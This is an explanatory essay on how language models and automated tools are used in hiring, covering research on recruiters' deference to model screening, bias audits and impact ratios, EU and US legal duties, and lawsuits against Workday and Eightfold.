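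Experiments usually give the reviewer the whole file, but at work a language model may already have summarised it, written the criteria or removed most of the applicants. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring decisions in *Resume-ing Control*, which draws on interviews with 22 American recruiting professionals who used it. Most felt fully in control, yet they described tools that drafted job requirements, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and then summarised the interviews.

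One recruiter used an automated agent to screen CVs. It approved 15% of them, and she said she could "almost blindly move" those candidates to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did only what she told it to. Another recruiter saw no need to double-check the candidates her filter removed. A third passed AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager and said people very rarely looked at the transcripts.

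If a model approves 15% of 400 applicants, the recruiter sees 60 people and can reject any who are unsuitable. Nobody reads the files of the other 340. The recruiter can therefore catch people the model wrongly approved but not those it wrongly rejected, who have the most reason to complain. Similarly, a reviewer who reads only a summary will miss anything it leaves out. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises organisations to treat the system as if it were making the decisions automatically.

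Several recruiters also distrusted applications that looked too polished, since applicants might have used AI to write them. These recruiters relied on gut instinct and "vibe checks" instead, and one treated bold type in a CV as a warning sign. Such judgments may bring back biases the employer hoped to remove, and they could penalise people who merely format their CVs carefully.

Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 19 from the 560 they approached on LinkedIn and three found through contacts and referrals. The interviews show how recruiters can lose track of a model's influence, but a sample gathered this way can't show how often this happens.

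### Recruiters on a working job site

Kaya and Bogers offer more encouraging evidence from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, where the first author works. They analysed 58,765 vacancies that its recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a matching model, not a chatbot, listed 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiters could contact people on the list and then search for others, or skip the list and rely on their own searches. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender in the search results.

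The study's measure works like an impact ratio, with women's selection rate divided by men's.

| How candidates were selected | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Model's top candidates, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| Their contacts from the list | 0.79 |
| Their contacts from later searches | 0.88 |

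Recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced group than the model's ranking would have produced, and found an even more balanced group when they searched afterwards. The difference between using and skipping the list is only 0.04. Kaya and Bogers report 0.063 in their text, but that doesn't match the averages in their table.

They conclude that people and the model together did better than either alone, but the comparison can't establish this. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start. The ratio also compares all the men and women in the database, not equally qualified ones, so it partly reflects which jobs were available. It was 0.59 among electricians and 1.39 among executives.

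The evidence that recruiters improved on the model's list is stronger, because it concerns the same vacancies. Closer attention may have helped. When recruiters worked without the list, the ratio was 0.69 among candidates they only saw in search results and 0.81 among those they contacted. The model may also have learned preferences from a time when recruiters could see names and photographs.

Jobindex doesn't learn whom the employers eventually hired. More balanced groups of contacts did not, however, produce fewer positive replies from candidates.

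### Who applies when a model is involved

Human review can affect whether people apply in the first place. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) asked 1,191 people in Britain to write short applications for an imaginary job based on a maths task. Each person then decided whether to apply under each of four arrangements. Applying paid £16 to the person with the best score in a group of four and nothing to the others. Not applying paid a guaranteed £4. The table shows the percentage who applied under each arrangement.

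| Who gives the final score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| A person who has seen GPT-4o's score | 32.4 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o, after seeing a person's score | 31.0 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o alone | 30.0 | 28.8 |

Applications from both men and women fell significantly when GPT-4o decided alone. When a person advised the model, women's applications still fell significantly. When a person decided with the model's advice, the falls were not statistically significant for either sex. Leaving the final decision to a person therefore seems to keep most applicants, but having a person only advise the model may not be enough.

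People who like to compete responded differently from those who don't. Among women who had avoided competition in an earlier task, the application rate fell from 23.4% with a human evaluator to 19.2% with GPT-4o alone. Yet GPT-4o rated these women's applications higher than any other group's, so the prospect of AI assessment put off some people who would have done well.

Applicants for real jobs may react differently. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a field experiment by Avery and others in which the share of women among the top applicants for technology jobs more than doubled when applicants were told that AI would assess them. Those women may have preferred a model because they expected human recruiters in technology to be biased.

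### Designing a better review

A reviewer could record her own verdict before she sees the model's. The employer would then know what she thought independently, and each disagreement would prompt a second look. In the British experiment, employers scored each application before they saw GPT-4o's score, and could then revise their own. But the researchers used this procedure to compare the four arrangements, not to test whether judging first leads to better decisions. Judging first also takes time, since someone has to read every file in full. That is easy to justify for five finalists, but for 400 applicants the employer could do it with a random sample that includes people the model rejected.

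A second reviewer, like a second model, helps most if her mistakes differ from the first's. If both reviewers see the model's recommendation, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second may also defer to the first. It is better to give the second reviewer the original file without the recommendation or the first reviewer's verdict.

Employers can't find out how closely reviewers follow a model just by asking them. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a study in which an algorithm influenced recruiters more than they admitted. An employer could add test files with deliberately wrong advice, such as a recommendation to reject a nurse who clearly meets every requirement, and count how many the reviewer corrects. The test would need a fair number of these files, because a reviewer who corrects 6 of 20 has a measured rate of 30% but a true rate that could plausibly be anywhere from 15%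 to 52%. The employer should also include files with correct advice, because a reviewer who rejects all the model's advice would catch every planted mistake.

Test files work only where the right answer is clear, as in the unequal pairs that Castleman and colleagues built. An employer can't use them to check whether a reviewer weighs experience against potential correctly. To look for bias, the employer has to compare the reviewer's decisions across many files.

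Time limits what any of these designs can achieve. Reviewing 400 CVs takes nearly seven hours at one minute each, and more than 33 hours at five minutes each. An employer that adopted a model to save those hours has little incentive to spend them on review. Green, a critic of oversight policies, told the Financial Times that the people who review automated decisions to ban Gmail accounts also have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

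A reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the system. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EDPS's advice, says reviewers must be able to act independently without fear of repercussions. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was used.

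People who can override a model don't always do so wisely. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others in which managers who overruled automated hiring recommendations tended to recruit less productive workers. The European professionals sometimes overrode the fair system in line with their own prejudices. In follow-up interviews, they asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their choices turned out. They also tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so a reviewer may need permission to challenge the employer as well as the model. An employer could ask for a short reason with each override and check regularly whether overrides help one group more than another.

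There is little direct evidence on how well these designs work in hiring. The reasoning behind independent judgment and test files is sound, but an employer should measure their results before relying on either.

### Whether requiring review can do harm

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the safeguard that American policymakers increasingly choose first when government uses AI. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined about 40 such policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can therefore make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable without fixing it. An agency may then adopt a tool without having to defend it, and when the tool harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the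 caseworker who approved the decision.

Green wants an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and to put this case to the public for approval. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should run without supervision.

Human review can do more than catch errors. A family seeking housing may have good reason to want an official who can hear about a hardship that no form records, even if that official would never notice a statistical bias. *Better together* also treats accountability as a separate benefit, so review might be worth requiring even where it improves few decisions. The Jobindex results also give some reason for optimism about the decisions themselves.

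These replies are strongest where the reviewer has something to add. An official who meets the family, rather than reading only the model's summary, can learn things the model doesn't know. It is likewise reasonable to hold a recruiter responsible for a decision if she had the time, information and power to change it. Her approval mainly protects the employer if she had only one minute and a summary.

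The replies also don't remove an organisation's need for evidence before it adopts the model. It needs this evidence most where later events won't reveal bad advice, as in the choice of a ward manager.

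## Audits, legal duties and the right to contest a decision

An organisation can test a model on invented files before adopting it, but it can learn how the model treats real applicants only once people apply. An auditor of a system in use needs to know who applied, what the system decided about each person and which groups each person belongs to. Employers usually collect the group information through a voluntary form that they don't give to the model.

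### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In 1978 four American federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which describe how employers should check their hiring tests. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a procedure puts a group at a disadvantage, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

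Suppose a hospital's model lets through 30% of the men who apply and 22% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.73, so the model fails. If it lets through 40% of the men and 38% of the women, the ratio is 0.95 and the model passes.

The first result could still be harmless. With only 50 men and 50 women, the model would have passed 15 men and 11 women, and chance alone often produces an 8-point gap in groups that small, though it almost never would with 1,000 of each. A real gap might also come from a requirement that fewer of the women meet, and the hospital would then have to ask whether the job needs that requirement.

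The second result could hide unequal treatment. Perhaps the women in this pool were better qualified, and 44% of them would have passed under men's names. In that case, the model lowered their pass rate by 6 points because of their names, even though the selection rates differ by only 2 points. A paired audit would detect this, so the hospital needs both tests.

An audit's result also depends on how the auditor groups the decisions. If a CV screen and an automated interview each have a ratio of 0.85, each passes on its own. But an applicant has to get through both, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. Pooling different jobs can also hide a problem. If equal numbers of men and women apply for two jobs, and the model passes 50% of men and 30% of women for one and the reverse for the other, the pooled ratio is 1. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools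 on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass an audit in aggregate while systematically screening out Black applicants.

An auditor can do little of this without a log. For each applicant, the hospital should keep the file as the model received it, the full prompt, including any standing instructions from the supplier, the exact model version, the temperature, the output and what the reviewer did with it. An auditor can't tell from the final score alone why a nurse with the right licence failed.

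An audit covers only the combination of model, prompt and cut-off that was tested. Karvonen and Marks widened one model's racial gap just by adding a company's careers page to the prompt, and a supplier can replace the model without the hospital changing anything. The hospital could keep a fixed set of test files, run them before any change goes live, and check the selection rates of real applicants again a few weeks later.

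### A vendor compares its product with general models

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares nine general models with Match Score, a product of Eightfold, on about 10,000 pairs of real applicants and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Eightfold, an American company that sells hiring software, published the comparison, and all of the researchers worked there. They used software to remove names and contact details from the CVs, and instructed the general models in the prompt not to judge anyone on race, gender or other protected traits.

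The study counted a candidate as successful if the employer invited them to an on-site interview, made them an offer or hired them. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The other columns give the lowest impact ratio for any group.

| Model | Accuracy | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and gender combined |
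|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that employers shouldn't rely on general models for hiring without extensive safeguards, and that employers don't have to choose between accuracy and fairness. Eightfold profits if employers believe this, so the method deserves a close look.

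The accuracy comparison favours Match Score, because Eightfold trained it on hiring data and gave the general models no examples. The test data also came from the company's own audit records. If recruiters saw Match Scores when choosing whom to interview, the product's measured accuracy partly reflects its influence on their choices. A model that predicts employers' choices well may also reproduce their mistakes.

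GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares Native American candidates, of whom it passed 59.3%, with Asian candidates, of whom it passed 76.6%. The margin of error is about 0.07, so the true ratio could be above or below the 0.8 threshold. The ratio for Black candidates was 0.86, which is above the threshold. Since the models never saw a name, the gaps must come from something else in the CVs, which could be a real difference in qualifications. Match Score's reported minimum is slightly too high, because the study's detailed results include a ratio of 0.897 for Native American men.

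Anzenberg and colleagues counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median, and GPT-4o passed 68% of candidates under this rule. Few employers interview that large a share, and the same difference in scores between groups usually gives a lower ratio of selection rates when fewer people pass. An audit should therefore use the employer's own cut-off.

The models in the study are now old. The study provides stronger evidence that general models can fail the four-fifths rule on real files than that Match Score is the right replacement for them.

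### New York City's audit law

New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios every year and must publish a summary. The employer must also tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

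The law covers race, ethnicity and sex but not age or disability. It doesn't set a passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although applicants could cite the figure in a discrimination claim. For tools that give scores, the city's method uses the share of each group that scores above the median, which has the weakness just described.

The law also covers only tools that replace human judgment or count for more than any other criterion. A recruiter who treats a chatbot's verdict as a second opinion is probably not covered, and the employer is the first to decide whether the law applies.

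Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day. The article also cites a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller that criticised the law's enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three quarters of those about hiring tools didn't reach the right place.

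Two complaints are weak evidence of how many employers comply. An applicant can't complain about a missing notice unless she knows the employer used a tool, and she was supposed to learn that from the notice.

### The European Union's rules

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Punzi and colleagues list recruitment, education and migration among the areas the Act covers, and the high-risk list also includes credit scoring and access to public benefits. Articles 9 to 15 require the company that builds such a system to manage its risks, govern its data, document it, keep logs, explain its outputs to the organisation that uses it, allow for human oversight, and make it accurate and secure.

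Article 14 requires that a human reviewer be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The system's design must also help her stay aware of automation bias. That awareness alone may not achieve much, since in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues even people who called the advice poor were swayed by it. The employer has a separate duty to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

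Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system's output has the right to ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Nurse B, who was turned down for the ward manager's job, might learn that a model scored her file, that the hospital interviewed only the top ten, and that her limited experience lowered her score. The explanation of her score would help her only if it were true. A hospital that copied the model's own paragraph of reasons into its letter could formally meet the request while leaving out what affected her score.

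An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for areas such as employment, credit and education to 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so job applicants probably can't use it before then.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to or that a law authorises. Where the organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

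Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based on automated processing alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a hospital probably can't avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter approve whatever the model recommends. If the recruiter really does reconsider each file, Article 22 doesn't apply and the applicant loses those rights, though she arguably needs them less.

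The GDPR lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she could demand an explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. One acceptable explanation is how far different data would have changed the result. An employer using a language model could produce this by editing the person's file and asking the model again, many times.

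### What a company can't learn about someone else's model

Employers and software suppliers rarely train their own language models. Punzi and colleagues, working with the software and compliance teams of an Italian bank, examined what happens when a company builds a recruitment system on another firm's model. The company that builds the system must meet the high-risk requirements, but much of the evidence it needs belongs to the model's maker.

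Article 53 of the AI Act requires model makers to give some technical information to companies that build on their models. Punzi and colleagues argue that gaps may remain. Commercial secrecy is part of the problem. Publishing a model's weights removes some of that secrecy but doesn't make billions of numbers understandable. When information is missing, the company building on the model struggles to show that it complies, the employer struggles to oversee the tool, and the applicant gets a poorer explanation.

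Their response is a checklist that turns Articles 9 to 15 into questions for developers, to find missing evidence before the system goes into use, but it can't supply that evidence. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that Olmo 3's training data included few examples about disabled people. A bank can check this for Olmo 3 because the developer published the data, but it can't do the same for most commercial models.

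Any customer can test a model for bias by swapping names, changing the order of candidates or comparing selection rates, without knowing how the model works inside. These tests can't show why a bias exists, what the maker changed in the latest update, or whether the model has a similar bias on a trait nobody thought to test.

An employer can also take on the builder's legal duties without meaning to. Under the AI Act, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its legal provider. A small firm that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore be responsible for risk management and technical documentation for a system it knows almost nothing about.

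### What American applicants have to prove

In the United States, the main protection comes from older civil rights law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and both excluded Black applicants more often. The Supreme Court ruled that such requirements could be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. This kind of discrimination is called disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991.

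A claim has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the unequal outcome. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to use an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

An employer that uses a language model could find the second step difficult because it may have no evidence that the model's verdicts correlate with job performance. An applicant could find the first step just as hard because she doesn't have the other applicants' results.

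The federal government now wants to narrow disparate-impact claims sharply. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion that calls the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear such claims will make decisions by race to avoid them. The leading example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was itself discrimination.

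The opinion would make all three steps easier for employers. It presumes that selection procedures are job-related and would hold an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and offer specific evidence of an equally effective alternative.

This concern has some merit for language models. A hospital that found a ratio of 0.73 could add points to women's scores, though it could instead drop a requirement that the job doesn't need. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, defends the older approach. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the law is right to judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

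A presumption in the employer's favour makes more sense for an arithmetic test for accountants than for a language model. Anyone can read the test and see how it relates to the work. A model's score looks equally relevant, but Roy and colleagues found a model whose output hardly changed when a required skill was missing. If employers don't have to show that a score is valid, few will have a reason to find out. And a law that depends on intent is poorly suited to a preference that emerged in training and nobody at the hospital knew about.

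The opinion doesn't bind the courts. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it neither amends Title VII nor ends claims by private individuals or under state law. It does guide federal agencies, and several have acted. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its rules on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis, which expects little immediate effect on private employers. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

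The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would remove the four-fifths rule from federal guidance, though auditors could keep using it and New York's law would still require impact ratios. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending employers' annual reports on the demographic make-up of their workforce.

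Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that it is now harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unequal outcomes. Stopping would be risky because private and state claims continue, and a later administration could reverse the policy while an employer's past decisions could still be challenged.

### The case against Workday

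The best-known test of these rules is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software and got none. According to HR Dive, some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, and he inferred that no person had made them.

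No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. The company denies discriminating, saying that its tools assess only qualifications and that its customers control their own hiring.

The dispute concerns three features that match people with jobs, not a recruiter asking a chatbot for advice. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant's skills with the job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch suggests people who applied in the past. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's account that two firms built the features from different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. A ruling could still affect suppliers of language models, because it would help settle who is responsible for a recommendation that an employer bought.

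An earlier ruling let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The judge, Rita Lin, rejected claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact. In May 2025 she preliminarily approved a collective action over age discrimination, which applicants over 40 can choose to join.

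On 22 June 2026 the judge ruled on Workday's latest motion to dismiss claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that claims under California's employment law can go ahead. People who live outside the state can bring these claims too, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in California. Under that law, a supplier can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is also liable.

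The judge also allowed a disability claim to proceed from a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer. The plaintiff alleges that the tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them. A language model could screen out a nurse with a two-year gap for cancer treatment in the same way, even if the application never mentioned cancer. The judge dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a claim about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

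In September the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, the age claims would have to continue individually.

Workday's November arguments show how hard such a case is to prove. The company contends that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data didn't include it. These are one side's claims, but the missing data are an obstacle whichever side is right.

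A long run of rejections is, by itself, weak evidence of discrimination. According to the plaintiffs' figures in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, roughly one in 2,600 people who sent a hundred applications would be rejected every time, which could be many people among millions of applicants. Real chances also vary with the person and the job. A rejection at midnight may come from an automatic rule, such as a licence requirement, rather than an AI score.

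The plaintiffs have tried to get better evidence and have mostly failed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe an order of 29 May 2026 on what Workday had to hand over. Workday had tested its tools for bias, but the court let it withhold the test data because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice and Workday hadn't submitted them to a regulator. Some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the customers' data on applicants, but the court refused to make Workday produce those data because Workday had no legal right to demand them from its customers.

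Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run their bias tests under lawyers' direction to keep them confidential. This may encourage more honest testing, because a company that fears the results may otherwise choose not to test. But applicants then learn only that tests took place, not what they found. A law like New York's, which requires companies to publish certain figures, avoids this problem for those figures.

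Workday had to produce its own workforce reports because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. The EEOC has proposed to abolish this kind of record.

### The claim that a score is a credit report

Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, the company behind the 2025 comparison, in January 2026, and the case has since moved to federal court. They argue that Eightfold's assessments are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that gives people rights over files that companies compile about them. This claim doesn't require them to show that anyone discriminated.

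The complaint alleges that Eightfold secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly gave applicants labels such as "team player" and "introvert" before anyone read their applications. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) identifies the score as the Match Score, the name of the product in Eightfold's study. These claims are also unproven.

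If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would have to tell applicants about the report in a separate document and get their written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer would have to send her a copy and give her time to respond, and she could then dispute any errors.

That would be a large change for applicants, who could see the file while it could still affect the decision. Seeing it would help them most in correcting factual errors. A nurse could show that she had managed a ward for eight years, not two. She would have more trouble disputing a score of 3 out of 5, or the word "introvert", because no document proves either wrong.

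The case may depend on whether Eightfold supplies a report about a person or only software that the employer uses to read its own applications. JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* describes the complaint's allegation that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and uses it to evaluate other people. That allegation supports the view that Eightfold supplies a report. When a recruiter pastes a CV into a chatbot, the chatbot seems more like the employer's own software, so a win against Eightfold might not apply to this simplest use of language models.

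### State laws and the model makers' own rules

American states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government, though unevenly. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions.

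California's civil rights rules for automated hiring took effect in October 2025. Employers must keep the data for four years, so a rejected applicant's lawyer can request it. The rules also let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias. An employer that wants to rely on its tests in court would presumably have to disclose them, which weakens the case for keeping them secret. Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* notes that suppliers may count as employers' agents, as in the Workday case.

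A separate California bill, SB 947, would stop employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers, and would require that workers be notified afterwards of their data rights. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, listed the bill on 1 October as awaiting the governor's signature, although the deadline was 30 September. Its main ban covers people who already have a job, so it would do little for an applicant who didn't get an interview.

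Since October 2026, Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills.

Colorado passed a broader law on AI in important decisions, due to take effect on 30 June. The company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that a duty to avoid unequal impact compels speech, and the Justice Department joined the suit. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general all asked for a pause, because the legislature might replace or amend the law before that date. On 27 April a judge suspended enforcement until he could rule on xAI's request for an injunction.

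Model developers also set their own rules. As of late 2025, OpenAI barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, education, housing, credit and migration. Google similarly barred automated decisions made without human supervision if they seriously harm people's rights. Anthropic required review by a qualified professional and disclosure of the AI's role for uses it listed as sensitive, including CV screening. But it applied those requirements only to consumer services, not to dealings between businesses, which may exclude much of the software that employers buy.

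These rules permit the recruiter's basic request if a person reviews the answer. They don't define how much review is enough, so a one-minute look at a summary might satisfy them. The maker can cut off a customer that breaks the terms, but it is unlikely to notice, and it can't monitor a model that an employer has downloaded. The applicant isn't a party to the agreement and generally can't enforce it.

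### What a rejected applicant can find out

The table shows what someone can usually get today if a model helped to turn her down.

| Situation | What she can learn | What she can challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Job in New York City, with a tool the law covers | That the employer uses a tool, and its impact ratios by race and sex | A missing notice or audit |
| Job in Illinois | That the employer uses AI | Discrimination, including unintended effects |
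| Job elsewhere in the United States | Often nothing about the tool | Discrimination, if she can find evidence |
| Loan in the United States | The main reasons for the denial | Errors in her credit file, or discrimination |
| Job or loan in the EU | The data held about her, and the logic of any decision made without real human involvement | Wrong data, discrimination, and a decision made by a machine alone |

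Nurse B has the most recourse in Europe, especially if the software made a factual mistake. She can ask the hospital for her data, and if it shows that the software attached the dates of one job to the title of another, she can have this corrected. If the mistake changed the decision, she has a strong case for a new one, though the hospital may already have appointed someone.

If an applicant for a hospital job suspects that her name counted against her, she can't confirm it from her own file. She would need to run the hospital's model many times under different names, with the same prompt and settings. Pasting her CV into a public chatbot would test a different system. This evidence is easy for the hospital to produce and nearly impossible for her, which is a good reason to make the hospital responsible for testing. She would also need other applicants' results to show an unequal outcome,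 so such claims usually depend on a group, a regulator or a union.

Her challenge is least likely to succeed if she argues that the hospital gave too much weight to experience, because no discrimination law requires an employer to value potential. If the hospital published its weights in advance, she can at least check that it followed them and argue for different weights before the next appointment.

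The hospital can offer more than the law requires, but it has to design the appeal carefully. If the model passes her 40% of the time, running her file through it again raises her chance of passing at least once to 64%, so she would benefit mostly from having asked for another attempt. To test whether a correction to her file matters, the hospital should run the old and new versions of the file many times each and compare the results. To reconsider the decision, it needs an independent second reviewer with the power to put her back on the shortlist.

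Appeals also give a misleading picture of how often a system goes wrong. People who never learned that a model was involved don't appeal, and neither do those who assume they deserved the rejection. If a hospital rejects 340 applicants, 5 appeal, and it reverses 3 of those decisions, it still can't tell whether the other 335 were sound. To find out, it would need someone to read a random sample of those files.
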